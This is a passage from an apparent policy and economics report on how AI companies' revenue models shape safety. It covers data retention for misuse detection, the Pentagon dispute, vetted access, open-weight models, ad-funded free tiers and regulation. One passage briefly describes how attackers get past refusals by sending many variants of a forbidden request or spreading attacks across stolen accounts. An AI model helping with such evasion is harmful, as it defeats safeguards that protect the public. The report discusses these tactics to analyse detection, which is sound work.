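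Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, similarly complains that the filing contains little about risks to everyone else. The length of the risk section is weak evidence of Anthropic's priorities, because a prospectus exists to warn investors. But the filing does show that selling shares, like selling tokens, doesn't produce a document written for the public.

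### The dispute over stored data

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began requiring business customers who used Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to let it keep their prompts and the models' answers for 30 days. Many previously had zero data retention, under which the provider deletes the text once the work is done. Eligible customers could still use that option with older models.

Anthropic wanted the data because some attacks can't be detected from a single request. *OpenAI官宣：你的数据一字不留！Anthropic隔天松口：你可以自己保管* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute by 新智元, explains that an attacker can send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through. Each version may look harmless, and the pattern appears only when software compares them. Criminals can also spread a large attack over many sessions and accounts, or steal a respectable company's login details.

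The requirement met resistance immediately. GitHub (2026) warned users of its Copilot coding tool that Fable 5, unlike the other Claude models in Copilot, required data retention for Anthropic's safety classifiers. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, limited its employees' use of the model over the retention requirement, according to Reuters' *Microsoft limits employee use of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026), which cited The Verge. Banks, hospitals and law firms often have strict rules about who may hold their data.

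On 19 August OpenAI previewed a system that it said would check for misuse without keeping business customers' data. The next day Anthropic said that customers would be able to store the 30 days of data in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic had already discussed alternatives with more than 100 customers, but 新智元 suggests that OpenAI's offer forced it to announce the plan early.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the compromise. Automated systems still examine a rolling window of traffic for signs of stolen logins or attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. But the customer can hold the data and the encryption keys, and any warning goes to the customer's own staff, so Anthropic's employees need not review it. Anthropic doesn't charge for this, so it still pays for moderation. Bonifacic's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy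 for Mythos and Fable model use* (2026) reported in late November that enterprise customers could now keep the data on their own servers.

The arrangement should work well against a thief who has stolen a bank's login, since the bank also wants to catch the thief. It is weaker when the customer is doing the harm, because the warning then goes to the people responsible. Anthropic gave eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until the system was ready. Anthropic says effective detection requires stored data, so for some months it accepted weaker detection to keep these customers. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, attributes the reversal to pressure from enterprises.

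Nobody has published a figure for the sales that Anthropic lost. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company discusses the problem on page 49 of its prospectus. Mowshowitz lists it among the likely causes of slower growth from July to September, along with unpopular Claude models, a strong rival from OpenAI and seasonal effects. Revenue still rose by 45% in those three months, to $16.8 billion, so the requirement cannot have driven away most customers.

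### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic took a harder line with the US government, refusing to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, then labelled the company a "supply-chain risk".

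Nolan reports that a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals court panel upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

The refusal put more than the government's own purchases at risk. Anthropic warns investors that the dispute could damage its reputation however the courts rule, and that other customers may delay buying, decide not to buy or demand extra protection in their contracts.

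Rijo reports that Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $4.7 billion at the start of the year to $11.6 billion in the spring, after the president's order. Sales might have risen faster without the dispute, but a provider whose product is in great demand can evidently survive losing an important customer. A company with few other buyers would find that harder.

The people these limits protect, such as citizens under surveillance, mostly pay Anthropic nothing. The case is therefore good evidence that a company can give up revenue to prevent harm to outsiders. Anthropic's motives may be mixed, since the stance could also help it recruit staff or win customers who share its concerns. Its legal form allows such a choice. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a duty to balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of the people it affects and with a stated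 public benefit.

The company was more flexible about data retention than about weapons and surveillance, because on data it could satisfy customers and still keep part of the safeguard. Its disagreement with the Pentagon was about those uses themselves, so storing the data elsewhere would not have resolved it.

### Verified access

A provider can lose fewer legitimate sales by relaxing its rules for customers it has checked. In spring 2026 Anthropic said Mythos Preview, an early version of its strongest model, was too dangerous for public release, partly because of its skill at hacking. Two months later, according to Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, it released Fable, a version with more safeguards. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to approved partners in limited-access programmes.

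Vetting matters because whether a model should answer a request depends on who is likely to be asking. Suppose that 1,000 people ask a model to find security flaws in a program, and that 10 of them are attackers. Each honest user gains $20 from an answer, and each attacker does $5,000 of damage. Answering everyone would produce $19,800 of benefit and $50,000 of harm, so the model should refuse. If vetting leaves only one attacker in 1,000, the benefit is about $20,000 and the harm is $5,000, so the model should answer.

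Commercial and safety interests partly coincide here, because vetting customers lets the provider sell answers it would otherwise have to refuse. But the provider earns as much from a badly vetted customer as from a well vetted one, so it has a reason to keep the checks quick and approve large buyers readily. Independent researchers and small firms may find it harder to qualify, even if their work is just as useful. Applicants for the limited models have to go through an Anthropic account team.

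Verifying a customer also gives little assurance about who is using the account today. A login is more valuable to steal if it gets fewer refusals, and Anthropic reports that criminals have already misused enterprise customers' stolen credentials. Monitoring therefore matters more when refusals are looser, but many of the customers most likely to pass vetting, such as large banks, are also the ones that most want to keep their data private.

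### Models that anyone can download

Business customers can also avoid a provider's rules by using an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the numbers that make it work. A company can run such a model on its own computers and retrain it to refuse less. The developer cannot see what the company does with it or take it back.

Suppose a business nets $10 per completed task with the best closed model and $8 with an open one. If it had to choose one model for everything, it would tolerate refusals on up to 20% of its tasks. If the open model improved until it was worth $9 per task, the limit would fall to 10%. As open models improve, the provider of a closed model can refuse fewer tasks without losing the customer, even if nobody's view of the danger has changed.

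A business can use both a provider's model and an open model, and send only the refused tasks to the open one. The provider then keeps most of its revenue, but its refusal prevents harm only if the open model cannot do the task. Refusing to write a fraudulent email, which many models can do, loses a sale and may stop only people who won't bother to try another model. Refusing to carry out a difficult cyberattack that only the strongest models can manage prevents more harm and drives away fewer customers, because they have no better model to switch to. Strict rules therefore lose a provider the least revenue in areas where its models are still ahead.

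Tsoy mostly leaves open-weight models to future work, but his formulas suggest how they might affect safety training. A better free alternative lowers the fee the provider can charge but doesn't change the most profitable amount of safety data to collect. The provider keeps investing the same amount in safety data until it can no longer make a profit, then leaves the market. This result assumes that safety data never makes the model less useful, so it does not apply to refusals.

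Customers may also choose open models to keep control of their data. Forlini (2026), in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, reports that more companies were considering open models even as the two providers competed to promise zero data retention. If a bank switches to a downloaded model because it objects to monitoring, no outside provider can check its traffic for patterns of misuse. A provider may therefore detect more misuse in total if it accepts weaker monitoring than if it insists on stronger monitoring and loses the customer.

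## Free tiers and the design of plans

Most ChatGPT users pay nothing. *ChatGPT’s free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately* (Dolan, 2026) quotes figures of 900 million users and 50 million subscribers, so about one user in 18 pays. OpenAI must expect to gain something from its free users, and what it expects to gain affects how much it can profitably spend on their safety.

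### What a free user is worth

One reason to serve free users is that some will subscribe later. At the invented prices used earlier, a subscriber is worth $370 over an average stay of 20 months, while a free user without ads costs the company $30 over the same period. If one free user in ten goes on to subscribe, the average free user is worth $37 minus $30, or $7. Ads are another reason, because the average user of the ad-funded service in the same example is worth $30 over 20 months even if she never subscribes.

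Suppose the company can send a distressed user's messages to a stronger model for an extra $1, and that this lowers the chance of her leaving for good by five percentage points. The company gains 35 cents if she matters only as a possible subscriber, $1.50 if she sees ads, and $18.50 if she already subscribes. Ads can therefore give a company more reason to protect free users, but only in ways that keep them using the service.

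Companies also want free users' conversations as training data. The value of a conversation for training depends on what a model can learn from it, not on whether the user can afford $20 a month. Rare conversations in which the assistant fails badly may be especially useful, so the company has a reason to look for them, although it can learn from a failure it did not prevent.

Market share is the hardest reason for offering a free tier to value in money. A large free audience keeps people away from competitors and impresses investors, and a free user counts as much as a subscriber in weekly user totals. A company that cares about this number has a reason to avoid scandals that drive people away, but less reason to worry about someone who uses the assistant every day and is worse off for it.

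### How ads change the other plans

In *Monetizing Intelligence*, Ji, Xu and Feng model a monopolist that chooses a quality, an ad load and a price for each plan. Quality covers how strong the model is, how long it reasons and how much customers may use it. Customers differ in how much they value quality, and the company can't tell them apart, so it has to design plans that each of them will choose voluntarily.

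Let θ be the customer's value for a unit of quality, *q* the quality supplied, α the ad load from 0 to 1, and *T* the price. The customer gains

θ*q*(1 − δα) − *T*,

where δ is the share of quality that a full load of ads destroys, for example because people trust the answers less or hold back private details. The company earns

*T* + *sq*α + *r*(α − α²/2) − *q*²/2.

The last term is the computing cost. *r* measures the ad revenue that doesn't depend on quality, and *s* measures how much more the ads earn when a better model matches them more closely to the user.

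The table applies these formulas to three customers. It uses the values behind one of the paper's charts, with an invented dollar scale. Supplying 100 points of quality costs $20 a month. A full load of ads reduces quality by 60% and earns $3, plus 8 cents for each point supplied.

| Customer's value for a point of quality | Plan without any ads on the menu | Plan when the company can sell ads | Customer's monthly gain |
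|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cents | None | 20 points, worth 8 after ads, for $1.20 | Rises from $0 to $0.40 |
| 30 cents | 50 points for $12.50 | 43 points, worth 24 after ads, for $5.63 | Falls from $2.50 to $1.71 |
| 40 cents | 100 points for $30.00 | 100 points, no ads, for $31.50 | Falls from $10.00 to $8.50 |

Without ads, the company offers the 20-cent customer nothing, although she would pay more than a small plan costs to run. This is because a good cheap plan would tempt other customers to switch to it, and the company would have to cut the prices of its other plans to keep them there. With ads, her plan brings in $4.60 from advertisers and $1.20 from her and costs 80 cents to run, leaving a $5 profit that makes her worth serving.

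The 30-cent customer gets a worse plan. Her ad load is 71% of the maximum, and the company supplies less because ads spoil part of what it supplies. The company also makes less from her, $7.16 instead of $7.50.

It makes up for this by charging the 40-cent customer more. Before the ads, she could have switched to the 30-cent customer's plan and still gained $7.50 a month. With the ads, switching would gain her only $4.16. Since her alternatives are worse, she will pay $1.50 more for the same service.

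The full model has a continuous range of customers and plans. With these numbers, everyone who values a point at between 10 and about 27 cents gains from the ads, and everyone who values it more loses. People who value it at less than 10 cents get a free plan that is full of ads and no use to them. The combined gains of the company and its customers rise, though customers as a group may lose.

OpenAI's menu resembles this one, with ads on Free and Go but not on Plus and Pro. That doesn't show that OpenAI made Go worse to protect the price of Plus. Unlike a monopolist's customers, OpenAI's subscribers can also switch to a competitor. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) asked 69 paying ChatGPT users how they would respond to a 25% price rise, and about 22% said they would move to a cheaper plan and 20% to a competitor. The sample was small and the question hypothetical.

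People may also choose plans less consistently than the model assumes. Rosendo-Rios and Shukla (2026), in *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms*, ran four experiments with 1,063 people. Adding one ad-supported plan between a limited free plan and a full subscription attracted both free users and subscribers. When there were two ad-supported plans, free users still wanted to move up, but subscribers tended to stay. They suggest that people like a middle option as a compromise, and that subscribers keep their current plan when the choice gets complicated. If so, people's choices depend on the number of plans as well as the quality and price of each.

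The model of Ji, Xu and Feng has no safety variable, so any conclusion about safety is an inference. A protection that uses a lot of computing, such as a stronger model for conversations about self-harm, resembles quality, so the company would provide less of it on cheap plans, partly to save money and partly to encourage upgrades. But few people compare plans by how well they handle a crisis, so making the free plan safer would lead few subscribers to downgrade. That leaves cost as the main reason to withhold the protection. A protection that costs almost nothing to run, such as a link to a crisis line, should be the same on every plan.

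### Limits on ads and cheaper computing

A regulator could limit how heavily a company advertises. In one of the paper's examples, consumers do best with a cap at 78% of the maximum ad load. Their total gain is about 18% higher than under a complete ban and 55% higher than with no limit. A moderate cap makes the cheap plans more useful, so the company has to offer its higher-paying customers a better deal to stop them switching down. But a much stricter cap removes the revenue that paid for the cheap plans.

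This example assumes that a full load of ads destroys 90% of the quality, which is implausible for a labelled box below an answer. At the milder values in the table, tightening the limit slightly would lower consumers' total gain, because some people who had gained service through ads would lose it. The model therefore shows that a moderate cap can be best, but not that it usually is. The cap limits how many ads people see, and a rule about labelling or separating ads would work differently.

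When computing gets cheaper, the company can offer better service with fewer ads and still earn more from ads. If computing costs halve, the 20-cent customer's plan improves from 20 to 40 points. She sees as many ads as before, but they earn $6.20, up from $4.60, because ads earn more beside a better service. The 30-cent customer's ad load falls from 71% to 38% of the maximum, and her ads earn $4.70, down from $5.20. In a version where each improvement in quality adds less to ad revenue than the last, Ji, Xu and Feng find that halving computing costs raises total ad revenue by about 3.6%, and no customer sees more ads.

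A company's ad revenue can grow because it has more users or because a better model has made each ad more valuable, so growth is weak evidence that the company is showing each person more ads.

### Whether to show an ad beside a particular answer

Zhang and colleagues take the plans as given and ask when a company should show a free user an ad. The company can answer each message with or without an ad, and the user then uses the answer or goes elsewhere. Ad-free answers raise the chance that she subscribes, while repeated ads make her more likely to leave.

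The best rule is to show the ad if

*R* × *P* + β(*W*₁ − *W*₀) ≥ 0.

*R* is the revenue if she engages with the answer, *P* is the probability that she does, and β discounts later earnings as before. *W*₁ is what the company can expect to earn from her later if it shows the ad, and *W*₀ is what it can expect if it doesn't.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that showing a free user an ad lowers the chance that she ever subscribes by one in 20,000, and that a subscriber is worth $370. The ad then costs the company about 1.9 cents in lost subscriptions on average. The company would gain money by showing an ad when she asks about hotels, if that ad earns 4 cents on average, but would lose money by showing one when she asks about spelling, if that ad earns 1 cent.

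In one model, ads go mainly to the people who mind them least and to the most profitable questions. When someone is close to subscribing, a higher subscription price gives the company more reason to withhold ads. In a simulation of 500 users over 20 periods, a company that always showed ads earned more at first but ended up with fewer users and subscribers. Switching to ad-free answers later did not fully reverse these losses. The result partly follows from the model's assumption that ad-free answers are what build up the experience people need before they subscribe.

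This model also leaves out safety, but the same logic suggests that a company would take the most care of users who are about to pay and the least care of those who will put up with anything and never subscribe. Two users on the same free plan could therefore have the same official protections and still get different service.

### Fewer messages instead of ads

OpenAI says free ChatGPT users who turn off ads get fewer messages and lose some tools, including image generation and deep research, which writes long reports from many sources. When these users reach a limit, ChatGPT may offer an upgrade or the option to turn ads back on.

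Letting free users turn off ads in exchange for a lower message limit gives a real choice to people who dislike ads but can't afford a subscription. However, the offer to bring back ads comes just when they want another answer. Someone who has turned ads off might reach the limit while describing a panic attack. OpenAI keeps ads out of such conversations anyway, but it mentions no exception to the message limit for them. An exception would cost little because few conversations are of this kind, though some people might pretend to be in distress to get more messages.

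### Which model answers

The most important difference between the plans may be the model that answers. In September 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison that OpenAI had begun testing a system that sends individual messages on sensitive or emotional topics to a reasoning model or a version of GPT-5 designed to handle them. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reported that three months later OpenAI stopped automatically switching Free and Go users to a reasoning model for harder questions. It is unclear whether sensitive messages on these plans still go to a stronger model.

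According to OpenAI, GPT-5.5 was available on every plan in mid-2026, with limited access for free users. In August OpenAI gave free users unlimited text chats with Luna, the smallest model in the GPT-5.6 family, while Plus and Pro subscribers got the larger Sol (OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026)). A "Think" button lets free users make Luna reason for longer but doesn't switch them to a stronger model, as The Decoder pointed out. OpenAI replied that Luna was still better than the previous free default.

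OpenAI's own figures support both points. On questions about finance, medicine and law, the share of answers with at least one factual error was 62% lower for Luna than for GPT-5.5 Instant, and 68% lower for Sol. Free users therefore got a much more accurate model than before, but Luna still gave answers with factual errors about a fifth more often than Sol, the model subscribers used.

These differences change quickly. In October, Moon (2026) reported in *GPT-6 is coming to all tiers of ChatGPT* that OpenAI was extending its next generation of models to every plan. But the plans still aren't equal, because a name such as GPT-6 covers models of different sizes and limits still depend on the plan.

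### Accounts, parents and training data

Some protections depend more on having an account than on paying. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, and families can use them without a subscription. They work by linking a parent's account to a teenager's, so they don't apply if the teenager logs out. Age prediction also relies largely on an account's history.

OpenAI first tested ads only on logged-in adults but now also describes ads for logged-out users. It says that these ads are suitable for all audiences and that ads with mature content go only to eligible logged-in users. This is a sensible precaution, but it protects a 14-year-old only from unsuitable ads and gives the model no indication that the user is a child.

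OpenAI may train on conversations from its personal plans, including paid ones, unless the user opts out, but by default it doesn't train on conversations from its business plans. This difference fits the buyers' bargaining power, since a bank can insist on confidentiality before it signs a contract, unlike a person paying $20 a month.

### Tests of free and paid versions

Shen, Hamati and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, made the most direct comparison. In August 2025 they wrote 79 messages with signs of psychosis, such as paranoia or grandiose beliefs, and 79 similar messages without them. They sent each message once to the version of ChatGPT available without an account, once to GPT-5 (the paid default) and once to the older GPT-4o. Clinicians rated the answers without knowing which version had produced them.

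Psychotic content multiplied the odds of a worse rating by about 26 in the free version and by between 8 and 9 in paid GPT-5. Both figures compare psychotic messages with ordinary ones, but headlines about the figure of 26 are easy to misread as comparing free users with subscribers. The multiplier was about three times as large in the free version, which is a better measure of the gap between the versions. No version answered psychotic messages reliably.

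All three versions performed poorly, but the difference between them is less certain. When Shen and colleagues analysed each version separately, the margins of error for the free and paid versions overlapped slightly. They also tested single messages rather than long conversations, and OpenAI has since replaced the models. If the gap persists, it matters particularly because people at risk of psychosis are more likely to be poor, and so less likely to pay for the better version.

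Nobody appears to have published a broad comparison of safety across the current plans. OpenAI has reported that its default model, a version of GPT-5, scored 92% in an automated test of how it handles difficult conversations about mental health, but the model a person gets now depends on their plan. *Evaluation of AI Chatbot Responses to a Standardized Patient Query* found that paid chatbots gave better information about a rare disease than free ones, but it compared different companies' products and measured the quality of the information, not safety.

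*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides a better method, though it didn't compare plans. The researchers ran more than 32,000 conversations between simulated teenagers and 18 models, and checked the replies against 22 criteria they had developed with clinicians. Without special instructions, the models failed on 43.3% of applicable criteria, with individual models ranging from 14.0% (GPT-6.1 Sol) to 62.4% (Gemini 3.8 Flash). The overall rate fell to 24.9% when a system prompt said that the user was a teenager and asked for extra care. The choice of model and what the company tells it about the user can therefore make a large difference, and both can vary with a person's plan or account.

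A comparison of plans would have to test the apps, because companies add safeguards to them that the API lacks. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* found that Claude answered a question about the lethality of firearms directly in all 100 trials through the API and in none through the app. Grok answered it directly in all 100 trials through the API and in 16 through the app.

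Researchers could hold the same long conversations on the same days while logged out and on the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, using adult and teenage accounts where possible. They would need to include harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, because otherwise a plan that refuses too much could look safe. Clinicians should rate the answers without knowing which plan they came from. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 700 conversations on each plan to distinguish a failure rate of 10% from one of 15%.

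Researchers should also record which model answers each message. If Plus does better than Free, the reason could be its stronger model or some other safeguard, and repeating the test with the same model on both plans would help show which. Researchers could also directly test OpenAI's statement that ads don't influence answers by turning ads off on a random half of their free accounts, checking that the same model is answering, and comparing the answers.

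## Promises, rules and liability that change the incentives

A promise or a law restrains a company only if breaking it would cost more than it brings in. As an invented example, suppose OpenAI could earn an extra $300 million a year by letting sponsors influence ChatGPT's answers, but would lose $2 billion in customers, fines and damages if this were exposed. If the chance of exposure is 5% a year, the expected loss is $100 million and cheating is profitable. If outside checks raise the chance to 30%, the expected loss is $600 million and cheating is no longer profitable. It therefore matters who can check a promise.

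### OpenAI's five principles

OpenAI published five advertising principles on 16 January 2026, about three weeks before ChatGPT carried its first ads.

| Principle | OpenAI's commitment | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Mission alignment | Advertising always supports OpenAI's mission and wider access to AI | Almost nothing, because the commitment is so general |
| Answer independence | Ads do not influence answers, and are separate and labelled | The labels and placement, but not the influence |
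| Conversation privacy | Advertisers cannot see chats, and OpenAI never sells users' data to them | What OpenAI offers advertisers, but not its internal use of data |
| Choice and control | Users can turn off personalisation, clear their ad data and always find some way to avoid ads | Most of it, by trying the settings |
| Long-term value | OpenAI does not optimise for time spent, and puts users' trust above revenue | Very little without internal records |

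The last principle covers time spent but not return visits. The goal of more daily users in the October 2025 memo would not have broken it, because brief daily visits add hardly any time. In February OpenAI said that independent answers, private conversations and meaningful control would "always remain true" of ChatGPT, but it left the promise about time spent off that list.

OpenAI's five principles never included two important protections, the exclusion of under-18s and the exclusion of topics such as health and politics. OpenAI described these as conditions of its test, and said it would "expand responsibly as safeguards mature". It has kept both so far, but it could relax them without breaking any of the principles.

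In March, OpenAI reported that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust. It did not publish the measures, and they would be a poor test of whether ads influence the assistant's answers. Most people in the book-shopping experiment by Salvi and colleagues did not notice when an assistant was favouring sponsors, so their trust would probably not have fallen.

OpenAI justifies the ads mainly by arguing that they let more people use its tools with fewer limits or without paying. R Street Institute's *Limiting Advertising on AI Platforms Would Be a Mistake* makes a similar case against legal restrictions, arguing that somebody has to pay for the computing and that restricting ads would lead to more paywalls. This is a good argument against banning ads but a weaker one against keeping them out of answers, since OpenAI says it already does that and still earns a great deal from ads. The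 argument also doesn't rule out limiting how many ads people see, which in some economic models can leave consumers better off than a ban.

CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, gives a cynic's and an investor's reading of each of OpenAI's principles. The cynic expects OpenAI to expand use, then make money from it, and "then call the monetization 'access'". OpenAI could do this without breaking its first principle, so the principle does little to restrain it.

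### Anthropic's promise to stay ad-free

Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* argues for keeping Claude free of ads. In its example, a user mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would explore likely causes, such as stress or habits, while one with ads would also have a reason to look for something to sell. Anthropic adds that developers still have a poor understanding of how the goals they set for a model affect its behaviour, so an advertising goal could have unpredictable effects.

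Anthropic also objects to ads that stay outside the answer. It argues that these ads reward a company for how long people spend and how often they return, even though the most useful conversation may be short. The earlier arithmetic supports this wherever an ad-funded message earns more than it costs. But Anthropic's statement that Claude's "only incentive is to give a helpful answer" is too strong, because a company can have the same incentive without ads. OpenAI was tracking return visits well before it sold ads, and a company funded by subscriptions needs people to renew.

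Its other main claim is that advertising incentives tend to expand once a company builds them into its revenue targets. ChatGPT's first year of ads partly supports this. OpenAI began with labelled ads for logged-in adults in the United States, and within nine months had added 82 countries, logged-out users, visual ads and sponsored agents. These changes expanded where ads appear and what form they take, but there is no public evidence that ads have begun to influence ordinary answers, which would matter most.

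Anthropic gives up less revenue by promising not to show ads than OpenAI would, because most of its revenue comes from businesses and Claude has far fewer users than ChatGPT. Anthropic has also used the promise in its marketing, so breaking it would hurt the company's reputation. Customers would notice ads immediately, and competitors would replay the commercials. However, Anthropic has left open the possibility of changing its mind, saying that it would explain its reasons if it ever had to reconsider.

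Tangermann's *Another OpenAI Researcher Just Quit in Disgust* reports that Altman called Anthropic's commercials "dishonest" and accused the company of "doublespeak". Altman said that OpenAI would never run ads the way the commercials depicted, and that Anthropic was selling an expensive product to rich people. He had an interest in saying so, but his point about who can afford the product is a fair description of the trade-off. Anthropic accepts that other companies might reasonably choose differently, and that ads users explicitly ask to see could avoid some of its concerns.

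### What the critics propose

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights doubts that OpenAI will keep ads in labelled boxes, because advertisers will want to use the personal conversation that makes ChatGPT persuasive. It asks regulators to require regular independent audits and separation between the teams that optimise ads and those that align the model, and to ban paid influence over answers. Separating the teams would make it harder for ad targets to enter training by accident, but it would do less to stop the executives who oversee both teams from deciding to include them.

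Zoë Hitzig, who had spent two years at OpenAI working on how it built and priced its models, resigned in the week the ads began. She explained why in a New York Times essay, reprinted as DT Next's *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit*. She does not think ads are unethical, and she expected the first ones to follow OpenAI's principles. But she worried about later versions because the company was creating strong incentives to override its own rules. People had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, partly because they thought it had no ulterior agenda. She compares OpenAI with Facebook, which once promised users control of their data and a vote on its policies, then dropped both promises under pressure from advertising.

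Hitzig proposes three ways to keep AI widely available with less reason to manipulate people:

- **A surcharge on businesses.** Companies that use AI for valuable work would pay extra to fund free or cheap access, much as American telephone companies pay into a fund for rural and poor customers.
- **A board with binding powers.** Independent experts and representatives of users would decide which conversation data OpenAI may use for ads and what it has to tell people.
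- **A trust or cooperative for data.** It would control users' data and have a legal duty to act in their interests. The Swiss cooperative MIDATA already does this for health records.

The surcharge does the most to change the incentive, because it replaces advertising revenue. A single company could hardly adopt it alone, since its business customers would move to a cheaper competitor or an open-weight model. The telephone levy avoids this problem because every carrier has to pay. With a fixed subsidy, each extra message from a free user would also add cost but no revenue, so the company would need some other reason to serve free users well.

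The board would take some decisions away from the people subject to the incentive, but the incentive would remain. Its value would depend on whether it could see internal data and whether OpenAI could replace its members. Hitzig cites Meta's Oversight Board as a partial precedent and concedes that critics question how well it works. Meta must follow that board's rulings on individual posts but can reject its advice on policy, and policy is what would matter for ads.

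OpenAI does not seem to have answered Hitzig publicly. When Senator Ed Markey raised similar concerns in January, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company would follow principles "designed to protect trust rather than optimize for engagement", according to The Verge Today (2026).

### When a broken promise is deception

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices in the United States. A claim counts as deceptive when it would probably give a reasonable customer a false belief that matters to what they buy or do. The FTC has long treated ads disguised as news articles as deceptive. An unlabelled paid recommendation inside an answer would probably count as deceptive too, as would the promise of answer independence if it turned out to be false. Regulators can therefore enforce a specific public promise, which also gives companies a reason to keep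 their promises vague.

A first violation is fairly cheap because the FTC usually cannot fine a company for it. Instead, the FTC obtains an order, and violating that order can lead to large penalties. In 2011 it accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises, and Facebook accepted such an order. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the order, about 9% of its revenue for the previous year. By then the order had been in effect for seven years, and Facebook's advertising business had grown enormously.

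In July 2026, FTC commissioners proposed a policy statement that would apply the deception test to companies that steer AI answers. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) explains the reasoning. Companies have marketed their assistants as giving the best answer they can, so a company that secretly makes the model pursue some other aim misleads its customers. Ordinary mistakes do not count as deception. A company can avoid liability by disclosing the other aim, but a line in the terms of service is not enough. The further the aim departs from what users expect, the more prominent and persistent the disclosure has to be.

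The FTC commissioners were thinking of ideology. Their example is a model trained to correct "historical injustices" in factual answers, and PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026) describes their criticism of a Colorado law against discriminatory outcomes. But Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) interprets the proposal as applying to undisclosed objectives that differ from what users reasonably expect. A hidden instruction to favour an airline fits that description at least as well as a political one.

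The digital rights group EFF (2026) wants the FTC to withdraw the proposal. It argues that having the agency judge which answers are accurate enough would violate the First Amendment, and that the proposal's vagueness would let officials pressure companies informally. The free speech objection is weaker against a rule limited to paid influence, because American courts protect advertising less than political speech and the regulator would only have to show that somebody paid. Disclosure also has limits, because labels did little to reduce a persuasive assistant's influence in the experiment on book buyers.

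The FTC is separately investigating OpenAI and Anthropic for possible harm to consumers. It subpoenaed both in October, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that the demands run to 50 pages for each company and cover safety practices, privacy policies and marketing materials. The FTC could use those documents to compare what a company promised with what it did. Nothing public suggests that it is examining ads or engagement specifically. Anthropic has told investors that the investigation could force it to change how it designs its models.

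### Rules for companions and children

Lawmakers have gone further when users are children or the chatbot acts as a friend. The table shows the latest known stage of each measure, including the FTC proposal and investigation just described.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who can act on a breach |
|---|---|---|
| FTC study of companion chatbots | Began in September 2025; no report known | Nobody, because it is a study |
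| FTC investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic | Open; FTC demanded testimony in October | FTC |
| FTC policy statement on accuracy | Proposal; comments closed on 31 July | FTC, under existing law |
| California's companion chatbot law (SB 243) | In force since January 2026 | Injured users |
| Youth AI Privacy Act | Approved by a Senate committee on 5 August | Public authorities, if it becomes law |
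| EU AI Act | Ban on harmful manipulation since February 2025; duty to disclose chatbots since August 2026 | Regulators |
| Revised EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 | Injured people |

For its study, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they "monetize user engagement" and how they test for harm before and after release. The answers could show whether teams that set engagement targets also decide on safeguards. The public will benefit little from the answers until the FTC publishes them, but companies that know they may be asked again have some reason to maintain good safety practices.

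California's law requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and, every three hours, to remind users they know are minors to take a break. An early version also restricted unpredictable rewards and other features that encourage heavy use, but legislators removed that part. The final law therefore requires some protection during long conversations but doesn't address why a company might want them. Its enforcement is stronger, because an injured user can sue for at least $1,000 per violation without waiting for a regulator.

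Other states are following. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) counted nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety by August and warned that conflicting rules would burden companies while doing little to protect children. Ambrose prefers parental controls, industry standards and safeguards against documented harms. But parental controls don't change the company's incentive, and they help only children whose parents use them.

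In January, Senator Markey's office (2026) published his letters asking the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Snap and xAI how they would protect people from manipulation if they put ads in their chatbots. He told OpenAI that ads could exploit users' emotional connection with ChatGPT. The companies had until 12 February to reply, and their answers do not appear to be public. A senator's letter carries no penalty, but a written reply would be another promise that a company could be held to.

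The original version of Senator Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act would ban companies from showing minors ads in chatbots, building in manipulative features that maximise engagement, profiling minors or training models on their data, according to the privacy group EPIC (2026). Companies would earn no ad revenue from users covered by the ban, so an ad-funded company would no longer gain by keeping them talking. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill unanimously, according to the senator's office (*Senator Markey Celebrates Unanimous Committee Passage of His Youth AI Privacy Act*, 2026). It also removed individuals' right to sue (EPIC, *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act*, 2026), which lowers the expected cost of breaking the law. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January, supporters will have to introduce it again.

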